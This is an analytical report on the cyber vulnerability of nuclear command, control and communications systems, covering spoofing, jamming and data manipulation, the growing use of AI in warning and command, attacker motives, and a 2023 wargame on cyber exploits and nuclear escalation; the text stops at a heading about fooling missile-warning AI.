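# Cyber vulnerability of AI systems in nuclear command, control and communications: spoofing, jamming and manipulation of signals

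## What is nuclear command, control and communications, and where is AI entering it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links through which a nuclear-armed state learns of an attack, decides what to do, and directs or restrains its nuclear forces. Nine countries possess nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*), and each needs some form of NC3. Only the American system has a large public literature. But the Pentagon keeps its rules for certifying equipment for nuclear use secret, so outside accounts rely on published doctrine, testimony to Congress and the work of former officials.

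The American system has more than 250 components, by the count of Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The armed services added them over decades as separate programmes, and most also carry ordinary military traffic. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, treat this overlap as a problem in itself, because an adversary who interferes with a conventional link may be interfering with a nuclear one.

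The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon statement of nuclear policy, gives the system five functions, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, sets out:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means noticing a launch and working out what it is and where it is going;
- adaptive nuclear planning, or revising the prepared options to fit the crisis at hand;
- presidential decision-making conferencing, which puts the president and advisers on one secure call;
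- receipt and execution of presidential orders;
- management and direction of the forces themselves.

The Pentagon's 2020 *Nuclear Matters Handbook* gives a different list of five: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Writers sometimes credit this list to the Review by mistake. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, used a shorter version in his March 2025 Senate testimony: detect, decide, direct.

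### One warning, from launch to order

When a missile is launched from a silo on another continent, infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of its exhaust within minutes. Most of that heat disappears once the engine burns out, and large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom take over tracking. The American rule of independent confirmation requires a warning to appear on both kinds of sensor, because heat and radar echoes are different physical evidence.

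The readings then go to processing centres. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses their data, while Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. Senators asked about this split in the autumn of 2025. Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, promised close oversight, including certification and end-to-end testing, in his written answers, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*.

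If that first assessment does not rule out the warning, a series of conference calls begins. Hays describes three stages. An initial session weighs the early data, a missile attack conference follows as the evidence strengthens, and an execution conference oversees how any order is sent. The calls connect the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command centre. A president who decides to use nuclear weapons proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him, and picks from the available options.

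Staff turn that choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and transmit it over several routes at once, including satellite, ordinary military radio and very low frequency radio. Very low frequency signals penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive its order without surfacing. Missile and submarine crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock, the permissive action link, which must be opened with an authorised code before anyone can arm them.

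According to Hays, an intercontinental attack may give as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and missiles from nearby submarines or regional launchers only minutes. The president must decide in the time left after detection and assessment, while leaving enough for the order to reach the crews.

The whole chain is designed to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president properly orders their use, and that nobody can ever use them without such an order. Specialists call this the always/never requirement. Cortino and Murphy describe its two halves as being in opposition, and details of the chain support this view. The designers of the electronic locks deliberately slowed the process down. A further code check makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also adds a step that can fail or run out of time during a real attack.

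### What an attacker could do to the chain

Two terms from computer security fit this requirement closely. Integrity means that data have not been falsified, so the track on the screen is the one the radar measured and the order the crew receives is the one the president gave. Availability means that data and links work when someone needs them. If crews accepted a forged order, that failure of integrity would break the "never" half of the requirement. An order that did not arrive would be a failure of availability and would break the "always" half. The match is not exact, because a falsified all-clear is also a loss of integrity but would break the "always" half by stopping a proper response.

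Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver processes as a real one. Jamming means transmitting noise or interference so that a receiver cannot recover the real signal. It is an attack on availability, and operators usually notice it because they can see that a link has gone. Data manipulation means changing information already inside the system, such as by editing an entry in a database of tracks or altering a file on its way between two computers. It requires access to the system but no radio transmitter, and how hard that access is to get depends largely on the equipment.

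The move from analogue to digital equipment gives intruders more possible ways into NC3. Many NC3 components are analogue, with dedicated circuits that each do one fixed job, and the Pentagon is only now replacing them. An outsider who wants to change what such a circuit does generally needs physical access to it. Digital equipment runs software, and writing, configuring and updating that software each give an intruder a possible way in. Digital systems also share suppliers, chips and communication standards, so a single flaw can turn up at many sites. Hays lists network and supply-chain security among the problems that were different or absent in the older equipment. Cortino and Murphy add that the new communications depend on internet-like networks that may not be proven under wartime conditions.

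The old equipment has weaknesses too. It breaks down, spare parts run out, and an analogue line gives a defender little to inspect after a suspected intrusion. Cotton's testimony describes a pilot programme, ordered by Congress, to fit NC3 sites and platforms with instruments that detect attempted break-ins. Such monitoring is far easier on digital networks. Digitisation also makes it possible to use AI, because machine-learning models can work only on digital data.

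### A fixed rule and a trained classifier

"AI" covers two quite different kinds of software in this field. One kind follows rules written by engineers. For the satellite, an engineer can write a rule that raises an alert when a spot's infrared brightness stays above a set value for longer than a set time while the spot moves as a rising missile would. Anyone with the code can read that rule, work out which readings will trigger it, and test cases on either side of its thresholds.

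To build a classifier, developers gather recordings, label each one (missile, wildfire, sunlight on cloud), and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. The model then computes a score *p(x)* between 0 and 1 for each new recording *x*, and the system raises an alert when *p(x)* is above a threshold *t*. With a lower *t*, the system misses fewer real launches but raises more false alarms.

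The classifier can pick up combinations of features that no engineer thought to write down. This helps because rules work well when inputs are predictable but less well in complex, uncertain situations (Saltini, 2023, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*). But the classifier's boundary between "missile" and "not missile" is encoded in millions of numbers, and nobody can work out where it lies by reading them.

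Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They link this preference to determinism, meaning that the same input always yields the same output. A classifier with fixed parameters can also be deterministic, but its owners have no reliable way to predict how it will score a recording unlike any in its training set. This is a serious problem for nuclear warning because there are no recordings of a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on test launches and simulations.

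### Where AI already works, and where officials want it

Nuclear command, control and communications has used automation from the start. Hays traces it to the 1950s, when computers in the American air-defence network SAGE processed radar data and guided interceptors. Early missile-warning radars automatically filtered clutter from their returns, and by the 1970s satellites automatically matched infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from the background. According to Mishra and Reiner, today's warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the technology semi-automated, which seems roughly accurate.

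The best-documented newer use is Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Operators there used to look at separate streams of data. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, and Mishra and Reiner report that this made threat assessment faster. They describe Pathfinder as an aid to general awareness and do not show that formal missile warning depends on it.

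There is less evidence that AI has been used to predict maintenance needs. Mishra and Reiner list this among the historical uses, in which algorithms analyze past failures and flag the equipment likely to break next. But the research they cite alongside it comes from an Army laboratory that trained algorithms for constrained, coalition settings, not for nuclear systems. As late as March 2025, Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force described predictive maintenance as something AI "could" do for the systems in her charge.

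Rose was speaking on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) covered the panel, which is the clearest public record of what officials want. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director at Air Force Global Strike Command, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. He argued that signals in future networks will travel in so many directions that a human operator will not know which paths an enemy has compromised. This would put AI at the "direct" end of the chain, where the risk is mostly to availability. An intruder who manipulated the routing software could delay or block orders, but could not forge one as long as crews kept checking the codes.

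Cotton wanted to use AI nearer the middle of the chain. In a talk that Trevithick quotes, he imagined a president asking how to carry out a plan and getting options back in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted help with surveillance data and with tracking the status of his own forces. In his Senate testimony, he added a defensive use, detecting intruders on NC3 networks. Hays reports that, at the sensor end of the chain, the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

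Beyond this, the literature is speculative. Hays discusses software that would simulate an adversary's reaction to an American move in near real time, and AI that would estimate which forces had survived a first strike. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to re-rank targets as intelligence arrives, and judge it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already entering NC3. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements to work with the US Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons laboratories. This inference is conjecture, and not very strong. The laboratories work on warheads and nuclear science, and the agreements, as the companies describe them, cover research and the evaluation of models' nuclear risks rather than warning sensors or command links.

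By contrast, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier about adopting machine learning "into the nuclear systems architecture", or with Neuman's remark that AI has to be part of the next generation of NC3. As serving officers, Cotton and Neuman are better sources on intent than Shanahan.

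Shanahan also argues, more persuasively, that AI will influence nuclear decisions from outside the formal system, through intelligence analysis, conventional sensors and projects such as Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies AI to surveillance data. Leaders might then not know that a model had shaped the information they were given. Attackers might also find these systems easier to reach, since not all of them have to meet nuclear standards.

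### The promise of a human in the loop

Cotton's testimony to the Senate is the central American statement on human control. He said that AI will remain subordinate to human authority, and that a person will stay "in the loop" wherever a step is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress included a similar policy statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025.

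The word "informing" in that sentence extends the promise from the launch decision to the warning and advice that come before it, where most of the proposed AI would sit. Other officials have promised less. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, on the same panel as Neuman and Rose, assured the public only that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon. Trevithick summarises the panel as wanting people in the loop or at least *on* it. A person in the loop must act before anything proceeds, while a person on the loop supervises a process that goes ahead unless someone stops it.

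Neuman gave a security reason for having a human present. He said that AI is only as good as the data it receives, and that a person should make sure the data are right. This is sensible, but the person can check the data only with a source of knowledge other than the AI's output.

Correll has since succeeded Cotton. He told Strategic Command's annual Deterrence Symposium in Omaha that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising NC3 and the nuclear forces, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he has also called for protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions and for coordinating autonomous systems with human control. Those remarks were about warfare in general, including Ukraine's drones, so they are not a new nuclear pledge.

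### Other nuclear-armed states

Saltini's 2023 study drew on confidential dialogues among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. She found that older AI techniques were already present in these states' NC3, and that all five governments endorsed keeping humans in the loop. It was unclear how far they agreed on what that meant.

Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War network with a single decision-maker at the top. It also inherited Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". David Hoffman's 2009 history, *The Dead Hand*, describes a Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike after the leadership had been killed. Once the leadership switched it on in a crisis, it would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and for lost contact with the high command. A small crew in a bunker would then decide whether to launch rockets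 that broadcast the order to the surviving missiles. In Hoffman's account, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Any claim that machine learning now runs Perimeter is conjecture.

China has a simpler system with little Cold War hardware to refit. Saltini and colleagues infer from this that it can adopt new technology quickly, but they do not report that any has been installed. The Chinese military is exploring what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, a general ambition to use AI at every level. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI must not replace human judgment in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

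Britain and France both treat AI as central to their national defence strategies, but neither has published much about AI's role in nuclear command. In 2022 they joined the United States in a paper for the United Nations that promised human control over nuclear decisions but did not mention AI. As a low-technology safeguard, each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell the captains of the country's missile submarines what to do if all communication fails.

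India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies. India's body has a political council, chaired by the prime minister, and an executive council that supports it. Pakistan's prime minister leads its National Command Authority, and a military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, manages nuclear matters. Saltini and colleagues point out that both countries concentrate their command hubs near the political centre, which leaves less equipment to protect but raises the risk that one failure disables the whole system.

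Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and discloses nothing useful about how it would command them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. It is unclear whether "automatic" refers to a machine or to standing orders for officers.

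## Who would attack these systems, and what would they want?

The nine nuclear-armed states are both the potential targets of attacks on NC3 and the most likely attackers. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, gives two reasons for expecting attacks to come from these states. First, breaking into a rival's NC3 requires long reconnaissance, experts who know its equipment, rehearsal, and a good guess at how its operators will behave when something fails, which is difficult even for the largest intelligence services. Second, an attacker has to plan for failure or discovery, and a state with its own nuclear weapons has some protection against retaliation.

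A nuclear rival would attack these systems mainly to limit the damage it suffered in a war. Strategists use the term "damage limitation" for destroying as many enemy weapons as possible before they launch, then intercepting the rest. According to *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020), the United States openly plans for this, Russia is thought to, and India may be moving in the same direction. Cutting the enemy's command links would delay its launch order while the attacker's missiles and aircraft hit the weapons on the ground.

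*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes a Cold War precedent, an American programme called Canopy Wing. It is known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a NATO source. The plans included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false commands to aircraft and the Soviet submarine fleet. The details are sketchy, and the methods were electronic warfare and physical strikes rather than hacking, but the plans suggest that a nuclear power has at least considered both blocking and forging its rival's orders.

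A spy service wants to read the system without disturbing it. Acton points out that access to a rival's command network might continuously reveal where its mobile missiles are, which no practical fleet of high-resolution satellites could do. The motive can also be defensive, since each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch.

A third state or group might want two of its enemies to fight each other. An insider might have a grievance, be paid by someone else, or believe that the war should start, and already has access that outsiders would spend years trying to get. Lindsay's scenarios include a launch engineered by an insider or by a hacker with falsified credentials, but he adds that explaining how such a person would get past safeguards designed to stop them requires strong assumptions.

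Terrorists and criminals are the least likely to succeed. Acton thinks no state would try to detonate another's weapons. He thinks a nihilistic terrorist group might, but doubts it could acquire the skills. Lindsay expects non-state groups to be hardly able to attack NC3. Criminals who want money have easier victims, and may matter more as suppliers to other attackers. Gartzke and Lindsay report that previously unknown software flaws sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market. All these judgements date from 2020 or earlier, so they do not account for how AI has since changed how hard it is to break in.

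### Five aims and the access each one needs

An attacker could try to cause a false warning, hide a real attack, block an order, forge an order, or destroy the owner's confidence in the system. The attacker's access determines how feasible each aim is. Someone with only a transmitter can send signals to a sensor or receiver from outside the system. Someone in the supply chain can alter a chip, a program or a trained model before the owner installs it. Someone with access to the network can change data or run commands on a computer inside it.

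| Aim | A transmitted signal alone | The supply chain | A foothold in the network | Who would want it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a false warning | Might mislead one type of sensor, but independent confirmation requires a second type to agree | Possible through an altered sensor part or a corrupted AI model | Possible where the sensor reports come together | A third party seeking a war |
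| Hide a real attack | Jamming might blind a sensor, but operators would usually notice | Possible if many sensors share the altered part | Possible if the intruder can remove or delay data before people see them | A nuclear rival |
| Block an order | Jamming might close one route, but orders travel over several | Possible if many receivers or weapons share the altered part | Possible at a command centre or on a shared link | A nuclear rival |
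| Forge an order | Not enough without valid codes | Not enough without valid codes or control of the equipment that handles them | Not enough without valid codes or control of the equipment that handles them | An insider or a terrorist group |
| Destroy confidence | Repeated unexplained interference may be enough | The discovery of one altered part may be enough | The discovery of an intruder may be enough | A nuclear rival, though any intruder might do it by accident |

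How far this holds for any one country's equipment is secret. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes some of the practical obstacles. An attacker must be within range and in line of sight to interfere with a radio relay, and must break the encryption to change a message. Satellite ground stations are easier targets because many are fixed. Cables are the most secure link because tampering with one requires physical access, though that is much easier to get under the sea than on a country's own soil. Supply chain attacks take many years of planning.

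Forging an order is the hardest aim because crews check the codes. Destroying the owner's confidence in the system is the easiest, and may not require the attacker to achieve any other aim. Even if an intruder changes no data, an owner who discovers the intrusion will wonder what else is wrong.

### A weapon that nobody can display

Nuclear deterrence works best when both sides roughly agree on what a war would do to them. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear weapons make this agreement unusually easy to reach. Showing off an ordinary weapon helps an enemy prepare against it, but knowing about a nuclear missile helps little, because one missile that gets through can destroy a capital. Soviet leaders could therefore parade their missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph the bases without losing much military advantage.

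A cyber exploit, a way to take advantage of a flaw in someone's computers, usually works only while the owner does not know about the flaw. Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and was reportedly American and Israeli work, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that had secretly gained the ability to disable a rival's NC3 would struggle to threaten the rival with it. If the state described the exploit in enough detail to frighten the rival, the rival would know what to fix, and a vaguer threat would look like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

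A secret exploit against an enemy's nuclear command system could cause a war. Suppose that states *A* and *B* both claim a piece of territory. In the bargaining models that Gartzke and Lindsay draw on, *A* prefers a settlement to fighting if the settlement is worth at least *p* − *c*, where *p* is what *A* expects to gain by fighting and *c* is the losses it expects. As long as *A* expects nuclear retaliation, *c* is much larger than *p*, and *A* would rather take nothing than fight. If *A* then acquires a secret exploit that it believes will stop *B* from launching, *c* falls sharply for *A*, *p* − *c* becomes positive, and *A* would rather fight than take nothing. *B* does not know about the exploit, so it still calculates with the old *c*, offers nothing and waits for *A* to back down. *A* cannot explain why it won't without losing its advantage. The two states may therefore go to war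 even though each is reasoning correctly from what it knows.

The outcome changes if *B* detects the intrusion. If *B* cannot remove the intruder quickly, it may decide that its position is worse than it thought and make concessions, or it may panic and fire while it still can. If it does remove the intruder, both sides again have an accurate picture of their strength, but *B* has learned that *A* was preparing to disarm it, which may make the crisis worse. A false alarm could produce any of these reactions even though *A* had done nothing. Gartzke and Lindsay think the undetected case is the most dangerous, and expect it mainly where a strong cyber power faces a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea.

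The logic is sound, but it requires *A* to trust its exploit enough to risk nuclear retaliation. Acton calls a perfect "kill switch" for a rival's NC3 fanciful. Nuclear states run several overlapping command systems and, given time, could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to send an order, so he thinks a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button". The attacker also cannot test the exploit on the real target. A careful leader who understood all this would keep *c* high and stay cautious. Lindsay accepts that a disarming cyberattack would be very hard to carry out, but he still rates the commitment problem as the most dangerous of the 21 routes to escalation he lists, because it is the only one in which perfectly clear-headed leaders would choose war. Theory alone cannot settle whether leaders would trust an exploit that much.

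### Attacks that look like preparation for nuclear war

A state might also damage its rival's NC3 while trying to do something else. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines satellites, radars and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also supply data to missile defences. In a conventional war, China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack them, and even a few successful strikes could leave the United States unable to watch for a nuclear launch. Washington might mistake this effect for the purpose of the attack, an error Acton calls misinterpreted warning.

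Acton adds a related danger, the "damage-limitation window". American leaders who expected to lose their warning and command systems might feel they had to act against the enemy's nuclear weapons before the chance disappeared. In a preface written after publication, Acton explains that he does not believe the United States could disarm Russia or China, but he worries that political leaders in a large war might not realise how poor their chances were.

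In his 2020 article, Acton extends the argument to cyber operations, where misreading can occur without anything being destroyed. People who find malicious software on a nuclear network cannot quickly tell whether it is meant to copy data or disable the system. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) makes the same point about preparations for an attack, which often look like espionage to the network's operator. Even if analysts proved that a program could only spy, they could not rule out that the intruder would use the same vulnerability to install something more harmful. Malicious software aimed at a conventional network might also spread to a nuclear one by accident. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and each of these is a possible point of contact between the two networks.

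AI could add more such points. NORAD's Pathfinder, for example, is useful because it combines feeds with different purposes. An enemy who attacked one of those feeds for conventional reasons might not know what else depended on it.

A state might also suspect an attack when there has been none. If it thinks its rival is very skilled, it may believe that it would not notice an intrusion, so finding no evidence of one would not reassure it. If an old component then fails during a crisis, the operators may blame sabotage, particularly if they would otherwise have to take the blame themselves.

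Most of this case is inferred from how the systems are built, and there is little direct evidence for or against it. Russian specialists disagree even about the basic vulnerability. Acton quotes three, including a former general in the missile forces, who considered nuclear command networks isolated and probably safe from cyberattack, and a fourth who called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. The history of false alarms is more reassuring, since none of the hundreds if not thousands that Lindsay counts in NC3 led to a launch. Schneider reviews wargames, surveys and studies of real cyber operations, and finds little sign that hacking makes crises more violent. But hardly any of that research concerns nuclear systems, and there is no public case of a state discovering an intruder in its NC3 while at war with another nuclear power. The misreading that Acton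 describes is plausible, but nobody knows how likely it is.

### Could a third party start a war between others?

In December 2016, the website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) uses this episode to revive the Cold War idea of catalytic war, in which an outsider provokes two nuclear powers into fighting and, like a chemical catalyst, comes out unchanged.

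Johnson argues that AI makes this more plausible in two ways. Attacking early-warning satellites and radars is still beyond most non-state groups, but AI could lower the skill needed. It could also help an outsider flood leaders with false information during a crisis, when they are short of time and more likely to rely on intuition. His 2021 article, *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, presents provocation as more accessible than acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a crude one.

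The Pakistani example supports only part of this. It shows that a crude fabrication, made without AI or an intrusion, can draw a nuclear threat from a senior minister. But the threat was a tweet, not a launch order, and a collective body makes Pakistan's nuclear decisions. Lindsay is also sceptical, because a plot of this kind works only if the victims are gullible and impulsive and cannot work out who attacked them. He thinks they might well identify the attacker, since so few organisations could have carried out the plot.

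Acton thinks deliberate catalytic war was an absurd idea even during the Cold War, when American strategists sometimes worried that China would try it, because China would have suffered too. He takes accidental catalytic war more seriously. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American military networks at the same time. If the United States found software planted by one of them during a crisis with another, it might blame the wrong country.

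In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that someone had hacked into military networks and, in the words of the White House official Richard Clarke, "assumed" that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Gartzke and Lindsay expect attribution to be easier in a crisis because the context leaves fewer suspects, but in 1998 the context led officials to suspect the wrong one. The networks were not nuclear and the mistake did not start the conflict, so the case shows only how readily people blame the enemy they already have in mind. On this evidence, ordinary spying by an outsider, if discovered during a crisis, is a more credible trigger for war than a plot to start one.

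### The 2023 wargame

These arguments all depend on guesses about how leaders would react. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) collected evidence by running the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Players took part online or at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, with some sessions in Argentina, Norway and Thailand. About 71% were American and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 15% described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts.

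Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which disputed a territory with "Other State", an equally powerful nuclear-armed neighbour. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit against Other State's NC3, and some had a vulnerability, which meant that intelligence reported Other State had such an exploit against them. Others had both, and a control group had neither. Each condition had between 27 and 30 teams.

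The wording for the exploit and the vulnerability was nearly identical. In both cases, the attack had a high probability of success and would cut off the victim's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with the exploit learned that it might not last, while teams with the vulnerability learned that nobody knew how to fix it.

In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in the disputed region, sent in security forces and declared the region its own. Most teams responded with diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. A third of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, a higher state of readiness, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, which 97 of the teams played, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering pre-emptive use, striking first because it expected to be struck. Of these teams, 85% ordered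 air attacks, 81% went on nuclear alert and nine (9%) used nuclear weapons.

The teams' choices varied with the cards they held:

| Team held | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used exploit, scenario 1 | Used exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
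| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Just over 30% of the two groups without an exploit wrote one into their plans | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | As above | 0% |

In the second scenario, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, and teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

Published figures for exploit use differ because they cover different groups of teams. The 45% for the first scenario covers only teams that held an exploit and had no vulnerability. Across all 115 teams, 19 used an exploit, or 16%, but about half of the 115 had none to use. For the second scenario, the published total is 67 of 97 teams, or 69%, including teams that invented an exploit. This total appears to be an error, because the session counts add up to 60 teams, or 62%, which fits the rates for the separate groups much better.

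Perhaps the strangest result is that several of these teams invented an attack on Other State's NC3 and made it the centre of their plan, though nobody had told them such an attack was possible.

### Why the fear of being hacked led to restraint

No team in the game said it used nuclear weapons because it feared losing control of them. Many theorists had expected this fear to make the vulnerable teams more dangerous, because a state that felt it would use its weapons while it still could. In the teams that had only a vulnerability, about 60% of players said after the first scenario that it had made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48% said so after the second.

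The players explained why in their comments. One doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real", and another did not think the team could launch at all with the enemy's exploit in place. Threatening to use a weapon that may not fire is risky, and trying to use it is riskier. Many players were also strongly averse to using nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. One team overruled a member who had pushed for nuclear use and removed that person as head of government.

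The game's design may partly explain this result. The vulnerability affected the team's ability to launch, so it made a nuclear strike look futile as well as urgent. The game did not test a team that still trusted its launch orders but feared losing its warning sensors. Such a team might have felt more pressure to strike first.

Exploits had the opposite effect. The most common reason players gave for using one was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many considered it less provocative than an air strike because it was covert and Other State might not be able to prove who had done it. The two countries were otherwise equal, so an exploit seemed to give a team an advantage, and the team might lose the exploit if it waited. Some teams with both the exploit and vulnerability cards used the exploit because they were vulnerable themselves and thought they had to act first.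 The vulnerability seemed to hold such teams back in the first, milder scenario, but not in the second.

The exploit also encouraged attacks by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces, which strategists call counterforce. Twenty relied on a cyberattack against NC3, and 19 combined one with conventional attacks. The other four planned conventional counterforce without the exploit, none of whom had received one. Schneider and colleagues attributed the pattern to overconfidence. The two cards contained the same warnings about uncertainty, yet players tended to trust their own exploit while sometimes playing down the enemy's.

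The game's results support half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, because people who believed they could secretly disable an opponent took larger risks. The game could not test the other half, in which a victim who does not know about the intrusion refuses to back down, because the vulnerable teams all knew they were vulnerable and no live opponent was bargaining with them.

Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating the launch decision or by predelegating it, which means authorising lower-ranking commanders in advance to fire. One team in the first scenario ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to announce this to Other State. Under such an order, a commander who mistook a broken link for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues do not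 say what share of teams made such plans.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) suggests another motive for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to react to Russian threats during an imagined invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, though not consistent across the three groups, that people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. Their experiments did not involve hacking, but a leader worried about the command links might find automation attractive both to guard against their failure and to make threats more credible.

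### How much can a wargame prove?

Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave teams an exploit more powerful than any state is likely to have. Earlier research had found that cyber operations barely change how crises develop, so they wanted a case in which an effect would show up if there was one. The percentages therefore describe a worst case, and using them as forecasts would be a mistake. Nobody adjudicated the moves, so an exploit never failed, Other State never retaliated, and no player faced the consequences, which made it easier for teams to act boldly.

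The differences in nuclear use also depend on very few teams. There were nine cases in all, so the gap between 21% and 11% could have closed if two or three teams had decided differently. The contrast between teams with an exploit and teams without one is better supported, because it also appears in the alert rates of both scenarios.

The results give little support to the objection that most players were not specialists. In the second scenario, six of the 48 teams that included a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons. That is about 12%, slightly above the rate for all teams. The numbers are too small to show that experts are more aggressive, but there is no sign that they were more careful. However, none of the experts was a head of state with real weapons.

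The game tested cyber exploits, but no team had an AI system that an enemy could deceive, and none received advice from one. The exploit achieved only one of the five aims, blocking orders, so the game does not show how a cabinet would react to a false warning or to a battlefield picture altered by an intruder.

### When operators stop trusting the data

In a theoretical article from 2026, Schneider considers the attacks that the game left out and argues mainly that the danger of a cyberattack depends on the shape of the network. Where a few large hubs handle most of the traffic, an attacker can be fairly sure that one success will have wide effects, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy may attack them in a conventional war and unintentionally cause nuclear escalation. A network of many small, well-connected parts is harder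 to disable, but if it carries both nuclear and conventional traffic, its complexity makes accidents more likely. The safest design has many small parts and carries only nuclear traffic, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient.

Schneider applies this to intelligence and warning. Modern sensors are so numerous and varied that disabling or deceiving one should achieve little, since software can compare its reports with the others and discard the errors. AI helps keep the overall picture usable when some sensors fail. She makes an exception for sensors that are the only source of a particular warning, and for large numbers of sensors from one manufacturer, which might share a flaw. Missile warning may be closer to these exceptions, because it still depends on specialised satellites and a handful of radar sites, however many other feeds Pathfinder collects.

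The weak point is the hub where the data come together. An attacker could try to shut it down by cutting its power or its cables, but Schneider expects backups to limit the damage. She is more concerned about an attacker who leaves the hub running and changes what it shows. She thinks the algorithms that sort the data are especially exposed to this, and as they become more complex, operators understand less about how they work. Operators who discover even a small manipulation might stop trusting everything on their screens. She considers attacks on data both the most likely and the most dangerous.

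This is in some tension with her own wargame, in which players who doubted their systems became more cautious. She also acknowledges that people have so far been very careful with nuclear false alarms. Distrust alone may well lead to hesitation, which would hurt the "always" half of the always/never requirement before the "never" half. It can lead to accidental use only if the state has already made itself less able to wait, by putting its forces on alert or by letting commanders or machines fire without a further order. Some of the vulnerable teams in the wargame did this.

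## Can altered sensor data fool an AI that looks for missile attacks?

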